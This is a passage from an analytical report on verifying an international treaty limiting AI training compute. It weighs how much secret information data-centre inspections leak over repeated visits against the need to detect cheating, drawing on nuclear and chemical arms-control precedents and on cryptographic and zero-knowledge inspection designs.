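But the rule conflicts with other protections in the draft. After a challenge inspection, inspectors must pass only pertinent information to the council, but if they file fuller notes with the technical body, it would have to send them to both governments. The draft also protects the identities of whistleblowers, and its commentary recommends intelligence agencies' practice of not passing on shared information without the source's permission. Read literally, the rule would require the technical body to give China a Chinese whistleblower's report, along with any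 American intelligence about a Chinese site. Article X does not settle which provision would prevail.

A host could dependably protect information from the two governments only by keeping it from the technical body. The draft helps somewhat by allowing lighter physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites and barring inspectors from removing data from a training facility. But a state would have to report any training run above 10²² operations in advance and allow supervised access to all its code and data. The technical body would share information about these runs with both powers.

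The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and restrict research into better training methods. A stolen training recipe would then have fewer lawful uses, but it could be very valuable to a state that planned to break the agreement.

The ISIA would also collect a great deal of information in one place. But Article X gives no government a right to the whole file, so the host would worry mainly about the agency's staff and whatever information reached the council. This protects the host but makes it harder for a government to check the agency's work. Majority voting could also expose a host to more inspections than the MIRI draft would, because that draft lets either the United States or China block an inspection.

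### Violations that only combined records reveal

Rules that keep inspectors or records apart would block many of these inferences, but they would also make cheating easier. Suppose the host in the four-site regime sends 20,000 chips from B to C and diverts 8,000 of them to a secret site on the way. At B, the count falls by 20,000 and the shipping papers show 20,000 chips leaving. At C, the count rises by 12,000 and the papers show 12,000 arriving. Both sites pass inspection, and only someone with both sets of records can see that 8,000 chips are missing.

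Those chips could do a lot of harm to the treaty. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each and 40 percent utilization, they would complete about 10²⁶ operations in a year.

Rounded counts would still reveal this violation. If every count were rounded to the nearest thousand, the calculated gap could be wrong by at most 2,000 chips, so 8,000 missing chips would stand out. If the host instead diverted 1,500 chips each quarter, a single quarter's gap could be a rounding error. But the total would reach 16,500 between the first and last visits, and the inspector could detect it by comparing the host's total at the start and end, after allowing for deliveries and scrapped chips. The IAEA looks for the same tactic with nuclear material and calls it protracted diversion.

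Detecting other kinds of cheating requires more detailed records. The host could hide 10,000 chips from each of the four sites and, before each inspection, truck the same 10,000 replacements to the site the inspector was about to visit. Every count would be correct on the day of the inspection. Comparing chip identifiers across sites would reveal that the same chips had appeared at different sites with no recorded transfer. But those identifiers would also let a rival follow the host's legitimate chip movements.

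Comparing different kinds of records can expose false declarations too. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing the power the declared chips should draw with the site's actual power use, since a large excess could mean the site has undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues describe a major AI company that claims to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations, which is suspicious only to someone who knows what the company normally does. They also recommend using suppliers' records and infrared images to look for hidden data centers, especially alongside inspections.

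The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) assesses Iran's nuclear program using all the safeguards information the agency had. After uranium particles were found at three undeclared locations, Iran repeatedly failed to give credible explanations and tried to clean up the sites. The IAEA Director General said the combined evidence showed that the three locations had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear program that ran until the early 2000s. The particles had already made each location suspicious, so combining the evidence mainly revealed the connection between the locations. The compilation rule protects this kind of additional relationship, which the inspectors in Iran needed to find.

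The case also shows the limits of combining records, because the agency reached its conclusion about two decades after the program ended. Tips from other governments can also mislead, and the IAEA has found that some lacked credibility. An inspector of AI data centers who compared everything would probably raise some false alarms, and each could lead to requests for more of the host's information.

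A training run split across sites would be one of the hardest cases. Suppose the treaty limits a run to 10²⁶ operations and the host performs 4 × 10²⁵ at each of its four sites. Each site passes its own check, but the whole run is 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, which is over the limit. The pooled reports might show training rising and falling at all four sites in the same quarters, but four separate lawful runs would produce the same pattern. To tell a split run from four separate ones, the inspector would need records of the data passing between the sites, and those records could reveal how the host had divided the training.

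## How much exposure states have accepted in past inspections

A host might refuse to hand over records of the data passing between its sites even if it had never split a training run across them. States have turned inspectors away for similar reasons for about a century, but they have also accepted some inspections that revealed a good deal. Past arms control is the best available evidence of how much exposure a host will tolerate, although none of those hosts was protecting an AI model.

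### The trade-off between transparency and security

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a deal to limit weapons requires monitoring that reveals enough to deter the host from cheating. The monitoring must also reveal so little about the host's other secrets that the inspecting state would not gain by attacking the host or outbuilding it. If no level of monitoring does both, the two states keep arming, even though a deal would save them both money.

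In each period of the model, the inspecting state either makes the host an offer or starts a costly conflict, which can be a war or an arms race. The host decides whether to allow monitoring, whether to accept the offer and whether to start building a new weapon in secret. Monitoring makes the inspecting state more likely to notice the weapon, but it can also improve that state's prospects in a conflict, because inspectors may learn where the host is weak.

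Suppose an attempt to build the weapon costs the host 2 units and has a 10 percent chance of success in each period. Success would leave the host 100 units better off than punishment would, so its temptation to cheat is 0.1 × 100 − 2 = 8. The inspecting state can offer a reward of at most 20 units for complying, and it withdraws the reward if the weapon appears or if monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. If monitoring detects a share p of those attempts, the host complies as long as

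(0.1 + 0.9 × p) × 20 ≥ 8,

so p has to be at least one-third. These numbers are invented, and they ignore the model's discounting of future payoffs. If the weapon were worth 200 units, monitoring would have to detect 89 percent of attempts, which suggests that inspectors will demand the most access where cheating would pay best.

The model has three outcomes, depending on how much the inspecting state can see without the host's help:

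- In a closed deal, spies and satellites already detect enough, and the host admits nobody. The great powers limited battleships in this way between the world wars, because nobody could hide a ship that took years to build in an open dock.
- In an open deal, the host admits inspectors, who can detect enough cheating without exposing too much else. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is Coe and Vaynman's main example.
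- There is no deal if inspections would expose too much before they detected enough. The great powers never agreed to limit their armies and air forces between the wars, since civilian trucks and aircraft factories could quickly serve a military purpose.

Britain's objections in the 1930s show that a host may be hiding weakness. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Ministers worried that France, a friendly state, might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it if it learned of the shortages. An AI company with thousands of idle chips could worry about its investors in the same way.

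The trade-off between inspection and secrecy can also ease without any change in the weapons. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realized that it could not accept such inspections at home. The two sides later settled on close monitoring of one factory in each country. Soviet political leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals were mostly using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence. A host that reviews its list of secrets may likewise find that revealing some of them would embarrass it but not harm its security.

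### What the model leaves out

The model does not include the mosaic effect. In it, the inspecting state's advantage depends on how open the host is now and disappears as soon as the host ends access, whereas real inspectors retain what they have learned. If the model included memory, each visit could make the security requirement harder to meet, and a deal that was safe in its first year might not be safe in its tenth. The CIA recognized part of this problem in a 1951 report, quoted by Coe and Vaynman, which warned that more frequent inspections would carry a greater risk of sensitive disclosures.

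The model also assumes that both states know how much openness would hurt the host, which was not true in Iraq. It includes only the harm the host would suffer in a war or an arms race, so it leaves out the loss to a company if a rival copied its training recipe.

Coe and Vaynman's historical evidence is broad but hard to weigh. The arms races they discuss account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but nobody knows how much of that spending an agreement would have prevented. Coe and Vaynman also rely on what officials wrote about the risk of spying, and officials who dislike a treaty for other reasons have a motive to exaggerate that risk.

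### Technologies with many uses

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the trade-off to AI using an idea from Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. They ask how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely the technology has spread through the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to look more closely if the uses look alike, and they will see more that has nothing to do with the treaty if the technology is widespread.

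Missiles in fixed silos are easy to inspect because their purpose is clear and inspectors learn little else by seeing them. Biotechnology is hard to inspect because a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets. Nuclear technology is in between. The same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, but there are few such plants, and inspecting one reveals little about a country's tanks and aircraft. In 1967, West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors working for the IAEA would steal its industrial secrets. It accepted inspections anyway, which had the advantage of showing Moscow that it was not building a bomb.

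Daley places AI data centers between the missile silo and the fermenter. They are large, fixed and use a lot of power, but one cluster may serve a research team, paying customers and an intelligence agency. Where an inspection falls between the two probably depends on what it checks. Counting chips is a bit like counting missiles, while finding out what the chips are computing is more like inspecting a fermenter.

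### Quotas on visits

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, not the results of technical calculations. The talks failed, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have required inspectors.

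Later treaties settled on larger numbers. The table compares them with the invented four-site regime.

| Regime | Limit on visits | What could build up |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missile treaty, 1988–2001 | 20 short-notice inspections a year by each side, falling to 15 and then 10 | Layout and routine of missile bases |
| New START, 2011–2026 | 18 a year by each side | Warhead loadings and movements of individual missiles |
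| Chemical Weapons Convention, since 1997 | 2 a year at most ordinary industrial plants | Equipment and production methods at a plant |
| Open Skies, since 2002 | 42 flights a year over the United States | Photographs of bases and infrastructure |
| UN inspections in Iraq, 1991–1998 | None | Knowledge of the government's security arrangements |
| Invented four-site regime | 16 a year, or 4 per site | Chip counts, power bands and training shares |

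The missile treaty's quotas fell over time and ended after 13 years, so the host could calculate that it would receive at most 185 inspections under them. Outside the quotas, the treaty also provided for visits to check the initial declarations, the elimination of missiles and the closure of bases, as well as the permanent watch at one factory. A falling quota suits a treaty that destroys a whole class of weapon, because there is less to check each year. It would suit AI less well while companies are still building data centers.

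New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Ten of these could take place at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which stayed under covers. The two sides also exchanged data on their forces twice a year, so much of what inspectors saw only confirmed what the host had already declared. They carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in 2020. Their combined quota for nine years would have been 324, so both sides evidently used nearly every visit they could.

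Russia refused to resume New START inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Vladimir Putin complained that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect Russian defense sites. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

A quota on visits protects some secrets better than others. Suppose each visit produces one reading of an unchanging quantity, with a typical error of 10 points. After ten years, seven visits a year would leave an error of 1.2 points, and three a year would leave 1.8. Cutting visits from seven a year to three therefore increases the final error by only about 50 percent. If inspectors instead ask one new yes-or-no question per visit, the same cut reduces the maximum leakage over ten years from 70 bits to 30.

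New START ranks among the most intrusive treaties on record. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification rules of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. New START received 57, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty 54, Open Skies 36 and the Biological Weapons Convention 19. The scores come from a two-day research event and depend on weights the researchers chose. They include the depth of access and the number of verification mechanisms, but not how often inspectors visit or how well they keep secrets, so a high score does not necessarily mean high leakage.

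### Confidentiality at chemical plants

The chemical weapons inspectorate visits factories that mostly belong to private companies, which makes it a closer precedent for AI than the missile treaties. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex, inspectors may take away only the minimum information they need, and staff may see a confidential record only if their work requires it. Where possible, the inspectorate must store information in a form that does not directly identify the plant it came from.

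Removing the name may not hide much from someone who knows the industry, since a country may have only one plant that makes a certain product at a certain scale. The annex also sets no limit on what an inspector can work out from ten years of visits to one plant. If an employee leaks a company's secrets, the inspectorate can punish the employee, but the annex frees the organization from liability. An AI company would probably want better terms than the annex offers.

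Some hosts have added limits of their own. When the US Senate approved the convention in 1997, it required the president to certify that no sample taken in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory, which kept the material that could reveal the most under US control. The convention itself caps challenge inspections at 84 hours unless both sides agree to more. No member demanded one in the first 25 years, so managed access is largely untested in a real dispute over chemical weapons.

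### Open Skies

The Open Skies treaty let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph whatever was below. It limited the photographs' resolution to about 30 centimeters, and every member could obtain copies.

In 2016 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that digital cameras on Russia's Open Skies Treaty flights, and later processing of the images, would give Russia valuable intelligence on American bases, ports and other infrastructure. When the Trump administration announced in 2020 that it would leave the treaty, it said Russia appeared to be using the images to plan strikes on infrastructure. It also accused Russia of breaking the treaty by restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia. Russia left a year after the United States.

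The complaint about infrastructure concerned the mosaic effect, since a single photograph of a port adds little to what published maps show. The case that the flights leaked information beyond the baseline was weaker, because by then commercial satellites could take pictures about as sharp as the treaty allowed, and Russia had its own satellites. The aircraft could still fly below high clouds and choose their routes, so they probably added something, but there is no public estimate of how much.

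The cap on image sharpness also protected the host less as image processing improved, and a limit on AI inspections could weaken in the same way. Daley advises a host to consider what an adversary might infer from stored data with future systems as well as current ones.

### How inspections in Iraq became a cover for spying

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with its nuclear program. The United States was also trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

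Iraq's Special Security Office was in charge of both hiding the weapons programs and protecting Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without also learning about his security. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, and he lived in them. Nearly all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind.

Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. The suspicion was reasonable, because Iraq had concealed much of its biological program until Saddam's son-in-law defected. But Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. An observer who does not know what else a host is protecting may draw the wrong conclusion from a refusal to answer.

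Coe and Vaynman think the United States and Iraq would have avoided the 2003 war if inspections had not endangered Saddam. That is a strong claim, since the American government also wanted him gone. They argue more convincingly that an independent inspectorate can in principle learn everything and report only whether the host complied, but that this works only if the host trusts it to keep out spies, and Iraq had good reason not to.

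### Preparing a site for inspectors

A host can accept more exposure if it prepares well. The Department of Defense's *DoD Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (2009) assigned the US military's program for such preparation to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The program trained teams to advise sites that expected inspectors or surveillance flights. It also analyzed which American secrets a particular treaty put at risk.

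Several intelligence and security agencies had to help. For example, the Defense Intelligence Agency could supply analyses of published literature, imagery and technology transfer, which cover much of the baseline. Defense contractors could request assistance, and other companies could sometimes get it if they paid. An AI developer without military contracts would have had to seek paid assistance.

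The instruction required every military organization involved in arms control to have cost-effective security plans, so the Pentagon did not expect to protect everything at any price. The instruction did not require anyone to keep a running total of what inspectors had learned across all their visits. Individual sites may have kept one, but the program's stated purpose was to prepare for inspections, and a host worried about cumulative leakage also needs to keep records after them.

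### Iran and the IAEA

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has since accused the IAEA of passing information to its attackers. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, repeated the charge against the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, in November 2026, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026) reports Iran's claim that earlier breaches of confidentiality also helped saboteurs.

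Iran had complained about this before the bombing, in a letter that the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). Iran objected to two decades of leaks and to the amount of detail in the agency's reports. It recalled that in 2005 it had asked the agency to bear in mind the threat of armed attack on Iranian facilities. It also quoted the agency's duty to collect only the minimum information it needs and to share none of it with any state, except what the agency's board needs to know.

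Grossi has called the charge of helping Israel "lies". He replied that the bombed sites were publicly well known, as was much of what went on inside them, according to The Jerusalem Post (2025). This argument about the baseline of public knowledge is a good one for the sites' locations, but it is less complete for details the public did not have. Even a known fact can become more useful to an attacker once an inspector confirms it.

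The public record supports only part of Iran's case. Confidential reports do reach the press. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) and the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) show that journalists saw one in November 2026, on the day the agency issued it. Iran also published documents that it presented as proof of collusion between Grossi and Israel, but The Jerusalem Post described some of them as publicly available records. Iran's intelligence minister separately claimed that Israel had spied on the agency, which would be different from the agency handing over secrets. Public evidence neither establishes nor rules out that inspection findings helped the attackers choose or hit their targets.

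Access has mostly ended all the same. In November 2026 Grossi told the agency's board that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Inspectors had not entered the bombed sites since the strikes. The IAEA reported that they had last verified Iran's most highly enriched uranium, more than 400 kilograms, a few days before the bombing began, although the agency's guidelines call for a check every month. The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025, because the strikes began on the day inspectors were due to visit.

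Suspected leakage is only one of Iran's reasons for restricting inspections. Iran has told the agency that monitoring talks cannot proceed under American threats of attack, according to the Associated Press. *Dispute over nuclear inspections shows how U.S. and Iran are negotiating* (Yamaguchi and Gambrell, 2026) reported that in June 2026 an Iranian deputy foreign minister tied inspections to a final agreement and an end to sanctions. Iran had begun to restrict access by 2021, well before the war. It can also use inspections to bargain, and might have stopped them even if it had trusted the agency completely.

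The case still shows that a host can use suspected leakage to justify ending access without proving that anything leaked. The inspectorate would then have the difficult task of proving that no information left. Other governments can add to the suspicion. Iran's latest letter complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program and asked the agency to keep its work confidential. A host has reason to worry about a mosaic when a state that receives inspection reports also pays for fragments of information.

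### What carries over to AI

The four-site regime's sixteen visits a year have a precedent in New START, which allowed slightly more but spread them over many more bases. Counting chips at declared sites resembles the missile counts that rivals have accepted. Letting a rival read training code has no close precedent among these cases. The nearest may be a rule in Iran's agreement with the IAEA, under which inspectors examine especially sensitive design information on Iranian premises and the documents stay there.

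AI data centers may also share Iraq's problem of keeping unrelated secrets in one place. If an intelligence agency rents part of a cluster, inspectors may need to examine its jobs to be sure they are not part of a forbidden training run. Moving such customers to separate buildings would help, but the host would then have to persuade inspectors that nothing forbidden was happening there.

An AI training recipe loses its value faster than most of the secrets in these cases. A missile silo stays where it is for decades, so a photograph from the first year of a treaty is still useful in the fifteenth. At the rate of progress that Patel and Han measured, a training recipe leaked at the first visit would, three years later, need about 6.6 times as much computation as a current one. A host could therefore tolerate more leakage about its recipe if reports went out late. Information about the layout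 of its power supply stays useful for longer, more like a silo's location, so the older regimes are a better guide to protecting it.

Delay, however, makes inspections less useful to the inspector. The battleship treaties worked because ships took years to build, while a large training run may take 90 days and fit between two quarterly visits. Daley points out that a regime provides no warning if it detects a forbidden run only after somebody has trained and copied the model. AI inspectors would probably want more frequent checks than any of the quotas in the table allowed, and the results would be most useful to them while the secrets were still current.

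The other large difference is that the secrets exposed under an AI treaty would belong to companies rather than governments. In a missile treaty, the government that exposes its bases also receives information about the other side's. Under an AI treaty, an American company might lose its training methods to a Chinese rival while the American government received the Chinese data. The company would have no reason to consider this a fair exchange, even if the government did. Chemical companies have accepted a similar arrangement, but inspectors at an ordinary chemical plant mainly need to confirm that it is not making weapons. An AI inspector may need to examine the process that gives the company its lead.

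Daley also warns of a cycle in which a host that fears spying gives inspectors less access, which raises doubts about its compliance and leads the other side to demand more. Private ownership of data centers could speed this up, because a company can lobby its government against each new demand. A state that expects to gain a decisive lead in AI may reject any deal. Past inspections are then little help in setting a limit on exposure, because even a visit that leaked no secrets would threaten that lead by revealing a forbidden training run.

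## Designing inspections whose leakage does not grow with each visit

If inspectors of AI data centers check as often as they will probably want to, the host needs checks that reveal little more after thousands of repetitions than after the first. The strongest designs keep sensitive information from inspectors entirely, while the weakest rely on inspectors to handle it carefully.

### Rules for inspectors and their files

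A quota on visits, the usual limit in past treaties, slows leakage but doesn't stop it if inspectors can ask something new each time.

Delayed reporting doesn't reduce the total either, but it makes the information older when it arrives. In the earlier example of a training share that drifts by about 5 points a quarter, an outsider who gets every noisy report immediately can estimate the current share with an error of about 6.2 points. If the reports arrive a year late, the share has drifted for four more quarters, and the error rises to about 11.8 points. The inspector also loses a year of warning unless the pass/fail results still go out immediately.

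A host that reports its figures late could change them in the meantime. To rule this out, it can hand over a cryptographic commitment on the day of the visit, which fixes the content of a record without revealing it. The commitment is usually a hash, a fixed-length number that a public formula computes from the record. Nobody can practically run the formula backward, but an outsider can guess the record and check whether its hash matches. A site with room for 500,000 chips has only 500,001 possible chip counts, and a computer could hash them all in about a second. The host therefore has to attach a long random number to the count before hashing it, and reveal both numbers later.

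Under a deletion rule, the inspector destroys each report after a fixed time. With a one-year limit, the inspector holds only four noisy reports at once, and averaging them leaves an error of 5 points instead of the 2.9 points from all 12. But the host can't verify that every copy is gone, and inspectors can't erase what they remember.

Deletion also helps a host that diverts a few chips every quarter, because the inspector can no longer compare the latest count with the first. As a compromise, the inspector can delete the reports but keep the commitments, while the host stores the originals and has to produce them if a suspicion arises.

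The treaty can also assign a separate team to each site and forbid the teams to share files. If the host trains at the same rate everywhere, each team can then estimate that rate only to within 2.9 points, compared with 1.4 for a team that pools all 48 reports. But no team would notice chips that vanished between two sites.

A stricter rule bars anyone who has inspected one company from inspecting its rivals. The computer scientists David Brewer and Michael Nash formalized it in 1989 for consultants with competing clients. A consultant may start with any client but, after seeing that client's files, may not see those of its competitors. A treaty that applied the Brewer–Nash rule to five rival AI developers would need at least five groups of inspectors, all from a small pool of qualified people. An inspector who had seen only one developer's data centers would also be worse at recognizing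 something unusual.

The rule doesn't stop inspectors from talking to each other or cover governments that receive everyone's reports. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya suggests that a host could insist on teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another. One government would find it harder to recruit such a team, but a larger team means more people who remember the building.

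### Fixed questions and wide bands

A host can depend less on inspectors' discretion if the treaty limits what the host has to tell them. One way is to require the same questions at every visit. Repeating a yes-or-no question reveals nothing new as long as the fact stays the same. If the fact can change at most once during the 12 visits, there are 24 possible series of answers. These can carry 4.6 bits, far fewer than the 12 bits from 12 different questions.

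Fixed questions make cheating easier to plan. Glaser, Barak and Goldston pointed out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012) that once the parties to a warhead inspection agree on thresholds, the host knows exactly which diversions will go undetected. The treaty could instead list 20 yes-or-no questions and let the inspector pick three at random on each visit. The host couldn't predict which three, and as long as the facts stayed the same, the 36 answers from 12 visits would reveal at most 20 bits.

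Reporting power in wide bands also stops further leakage while the reported band stays the same, but it could let a site hide extra chips. A site that draws 312 megawatts and reports "300 to 350" could add almost 38 megawatts without changing its report. At 1.74 kilowatts per chip, that is enough for about 21,800 chips, which could complete 10²⁶ operations in a little over four months. The inspector would need another check, such as a rounded chip count.

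Leakage at the edges of the bands is easier to reduce. The treaty could let the host keep reporting the same band until the site's power is at least 20 megawatts outside it. A site that averages 343 megawatts, with fluctuations of about 10 megawatts, would then have only a 4 percent chance of changing its report during 12 visits. The inspector would have to accept that a report might be wrong by up to 20 megawatts. This rule would not hide steady growth, because the reported band would eventually change and reveal roughly when the site's power crossed the boundary.

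### Reusing the same noise

The host can prevent outsiders from averaging away the noise in its reported training share by drawing the noise once and reusing it. If the true share is 60 percent and the first noisy report is 64 percent, the host reports 64 percent at every visit until the true share changes. The typical error stays at 10 points, and the privacy loss for a difference of 0.7 points stays at ε = 0.1. If the host drew new noise at each visit, the loss would reach 1.2 after 12 visits.

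The flaw is that a new draw reveals that the share has changed. If the reports read 64, 64, 64, 64 and 51, an outsider knows that the share changed between the fourth and fifth visits, even if it moved by only a tenth of a point. Fresh noise at every visit would have hidden such a small change. With daily reports, the outsider would learn the exact day of the change, which could be the day a training run started.

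Reusing the same error at each visit reveals more than repeating the same report. If the host always adds 4 points, a rise in the true share from 60 to 66.8 percent moves the report from 64 to 70.8, and an inspector can find the exact rise by subtracting one report from the other.

Adding fresh noise to the lasting noise helps hide a new draw of the lasting noise for a while. If both have a typical size of 10 points, a new draw typically shifts the reports by about 14 points. An outsider with six reports from before the draw and six from after it can measure that shift with an error of 5.8 points, and so will often detect the change.

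A fixed calendar works better. The host draws new noise every January, whether or not the share has changed, and repeats January's report for the rest of the year. Outsiders therefore learn nothing from a new number about when the share changed. Leakage still grows, but once a year instead of at every visit. If the share never changes, for example, outsiders can use three annual reports to reduce the error to 5.8 points. The drawback is that the inspector's figures can be almost a year old.

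Even a current figure would be imprecise. Ten percent of the chip time at site A is equivalent to about 18,000 chips, which could complete 10²⁶ operations in 161 days. Cankaya expects rough totals, such as the split of computing between training and serving users, would not be enough to catch secret AI development even without the noise.

The inspector also has to know that the host didn't choose noise that suits it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a coin-flip protocol for a related purpose. Each side commits to a random number before either reveals one, and they combine the two. For the training share, the host would have to keep its own number secret, or the inspector could subtract the noise. The host could commit to a secret number, let the inspector supply a public one, and use the combination as the noise.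 Somebody would still have to check that the host started from the true share.

### Information barriers

An information barrier is a device or procedure that processes secret measurements and releases only an agreed answer, often pass or fail. Nuclear laboratories have built several to check warheads without revealing their design. Sandia National Laboratories' Trusted Radiation Identification System, for example, compares an object's gamma radiation with a stored reference, using only 16 numbers. Where separate teams inspect data centers, a barrier could add up the chip counts from all the sites and report only whether the total matches the shipping records.

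An honest barrier leaks very little when the host obeys the treaty, because everybody expects a pass. If the chance of a failure is q, the average information in an answer is

H(q) = −q × log₂(q) − (1 − q) × log₂(1 − q) bits.

For q = 0.1 percent, this is about 0.011 bits.

It is hard for either side to trust the barrier. The host has to be sure that the device can't reveal secrets (certification), and the inspector has to be sure that its answers are real (authentication). A device from the host may contain a hidden switch that turns every answer into a pass. Philippe, Barak and Glaser warn in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2015) that a device from the inspector could use its pass and fail results to encode the answer to a different question that the host doesn't know about. A device rigged this way could leak up to one bit per answer.

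One proposed remedy is a barrier device that the inspector supplies and the host keeps. The host runs the inspection with it, commits to the results without revealing them, and then tests the device however it likes, including by taking it apart. The host releases the results only once it is convinced that the device did only what it was supposed to do. Because each device is used once, it can't collect secrets over several visits. The inspector has to supply a new one each time and let the host study how it works.

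*Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) reported that nobody had yet successfully authenticated an information barrier. The United States had once certified one for use on a classified object with Russian visitors present, but the visitors had no means of checking it. The paper proposed a design to make at least the stored reference easier to trust. The host punches 12 numbers that describe a genuine warhead's radiation into a card, along with random padding, and the inspector records the card's hash. At every later inspection, the device displays the same hash again, which proves that the host hasn't swapped the card but reveals nothing new.

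In a test of the design, a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball passed all 100 measurements. The threshold would wrongly fail about one genuine object in 1,000, so the two sides would need a procedure for handling these false failures.

### Zero-knowledge warhead verification

Some protocols avoid recording the secret at all. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2012) explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles, say 37, and wants to prove to Bob that the numbers match without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, choosing a random number for each pair and pouring that many marbles into both buckets. Bob checks nine pairs of his choice. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If those buckets held 5,412 marbles each, Bob now counts 5,449 in both, so the bags match. If Alice had rigged one pair, there would have been only a one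 in ten chance that Bob left it for last.

How well this hides the 37 over many repetitions depends on how Alice chooses her random numbers. Philippe and colleagues call a proof perfect zero-knowledge if the inspector's observations have exactly the same probabilities for every secret that fits the claim. They call it statistical zero-knowledge if the probabilities may differ, but by too little for the inspector to tell the secrets apart.

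Suppose Alice picks each random number evenly from 0 to 9,999. If a bag holds 37 marbles, Bob's count can be anything from 37 to 10,036, and if it holds 38, anything from 38 to 10,037. A count of exactly 37 would rule out 38 marbles, but the chance of that is only one in 10,000, so the proof is statistical. After 12 proofs with fresh random numbers, there is a 0.12 percent chance that Bob can tell 37 from 38. After 10,000 proofs, the chance is 63 percent.

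Alice can make the secrecy perfect by using a counter that returns to 0 after 9,999. Every result is then equally likely, whatever the bags contain, so the ten-thousandth proof reveals no more than the first. In simulations by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, each pixel of a neutron detector counted the same way, from 0 to 7 and then back to 0, so a pixel that started at 5 and added 4 ended at 1. A single detector showed only random values. Comparing two detectors that had started with the same random values showed whether a warhead matched the reference, and revealed when 800 grams of plutonium had been removed.

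In 2014 the same three researchers published a version in *Nature* that works like a photographic negative. The host loads each detector in advance with the inverse of a genuine warhead's image. Scanning a genuine warhead then brings every pixel to about the same count. The inspector decides at the last minute which detector to use with which object, so the host can't prepare a special negative for a fake. Philippe and colleagues calculate that if one of 25 objects is a fake, the host has a 96 percent chance of getting caught, because it has to guess which of 26 detectors the inspector will pair with the fake.

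### Sandia's criticisms

*Zero Knowledge Protocol* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, 2015) reviewed the *Nature* version and found that real equipment could leak information slowly even when every test passed. If the warhead is slightly out of line with the negative, pixels along its edges record slightly too many counts on one side and too few on the other. This error may be far too small to notice in one image, but it is in the same direction every time, so it adds up over repeated images. Errors in the neutron dose also add up.

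Suppose, for example, that each pixel should collect 1,000 counts, with random noise of about 32, and a misalignment adds 5 counts along an edge. After averaging 12 images, the extra counts in any one pixel are still only about half the size of the noise. But if an inspector also averages 100 pixels along the edge, the extra counts are 5.5 times as large as the noise, and the inspector can trace the outline of a secret part.

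A failed test reveals more, because the image shows part of the negative. If no neutrons arrive at all, the detector shows the whole negative. Before trusting the equipment, the inspector would reasonably want to see it reject a fake, but that demonstration could reveal the design of a genuine warhead.

Marleau and colleagues had several other objections:

- The tests show only that objects are alike. They could all be identical empty containers, so the inspector needs a genuine reference warhead and has to guard it between inspections.
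- Cryptographers can repeat a test thousands of times to overcome errors, but a neutron measurement may take hours. More than a few tens of measurements per object are probably unrealistic.
- A host might fail a test on purpose, perhaps to keep its neighbors uncertain about its weapons.

One proposal is to mix the pixels before counting them, so that the inspector can't tell where an excess occurred, though the spread of the counts might still reveal something. The host could also keep the detectors and the results. This would prevent anybody from comparing many inspections, but it would give the inspector less reason to trust the outcome.

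These criticisms mostly concern physical measurements. Computers can repeat a digital check exactly and easily, and comparing hashes requires no physical alignment. But failed tests and the need for trusted equipment cause similar problems in a data center.

### Keeping the evidence inside the data center

Cankaya's working paper applies the same ideas to AI. Commitments leave the site, computers examine random samples inside it, and only an agreed verdict comes out. The process has six steps:

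1. The host isolates a group of chips so that all their traffic with the outside passes through a few cables. Network taps on those cables hash the data without interpreting it.
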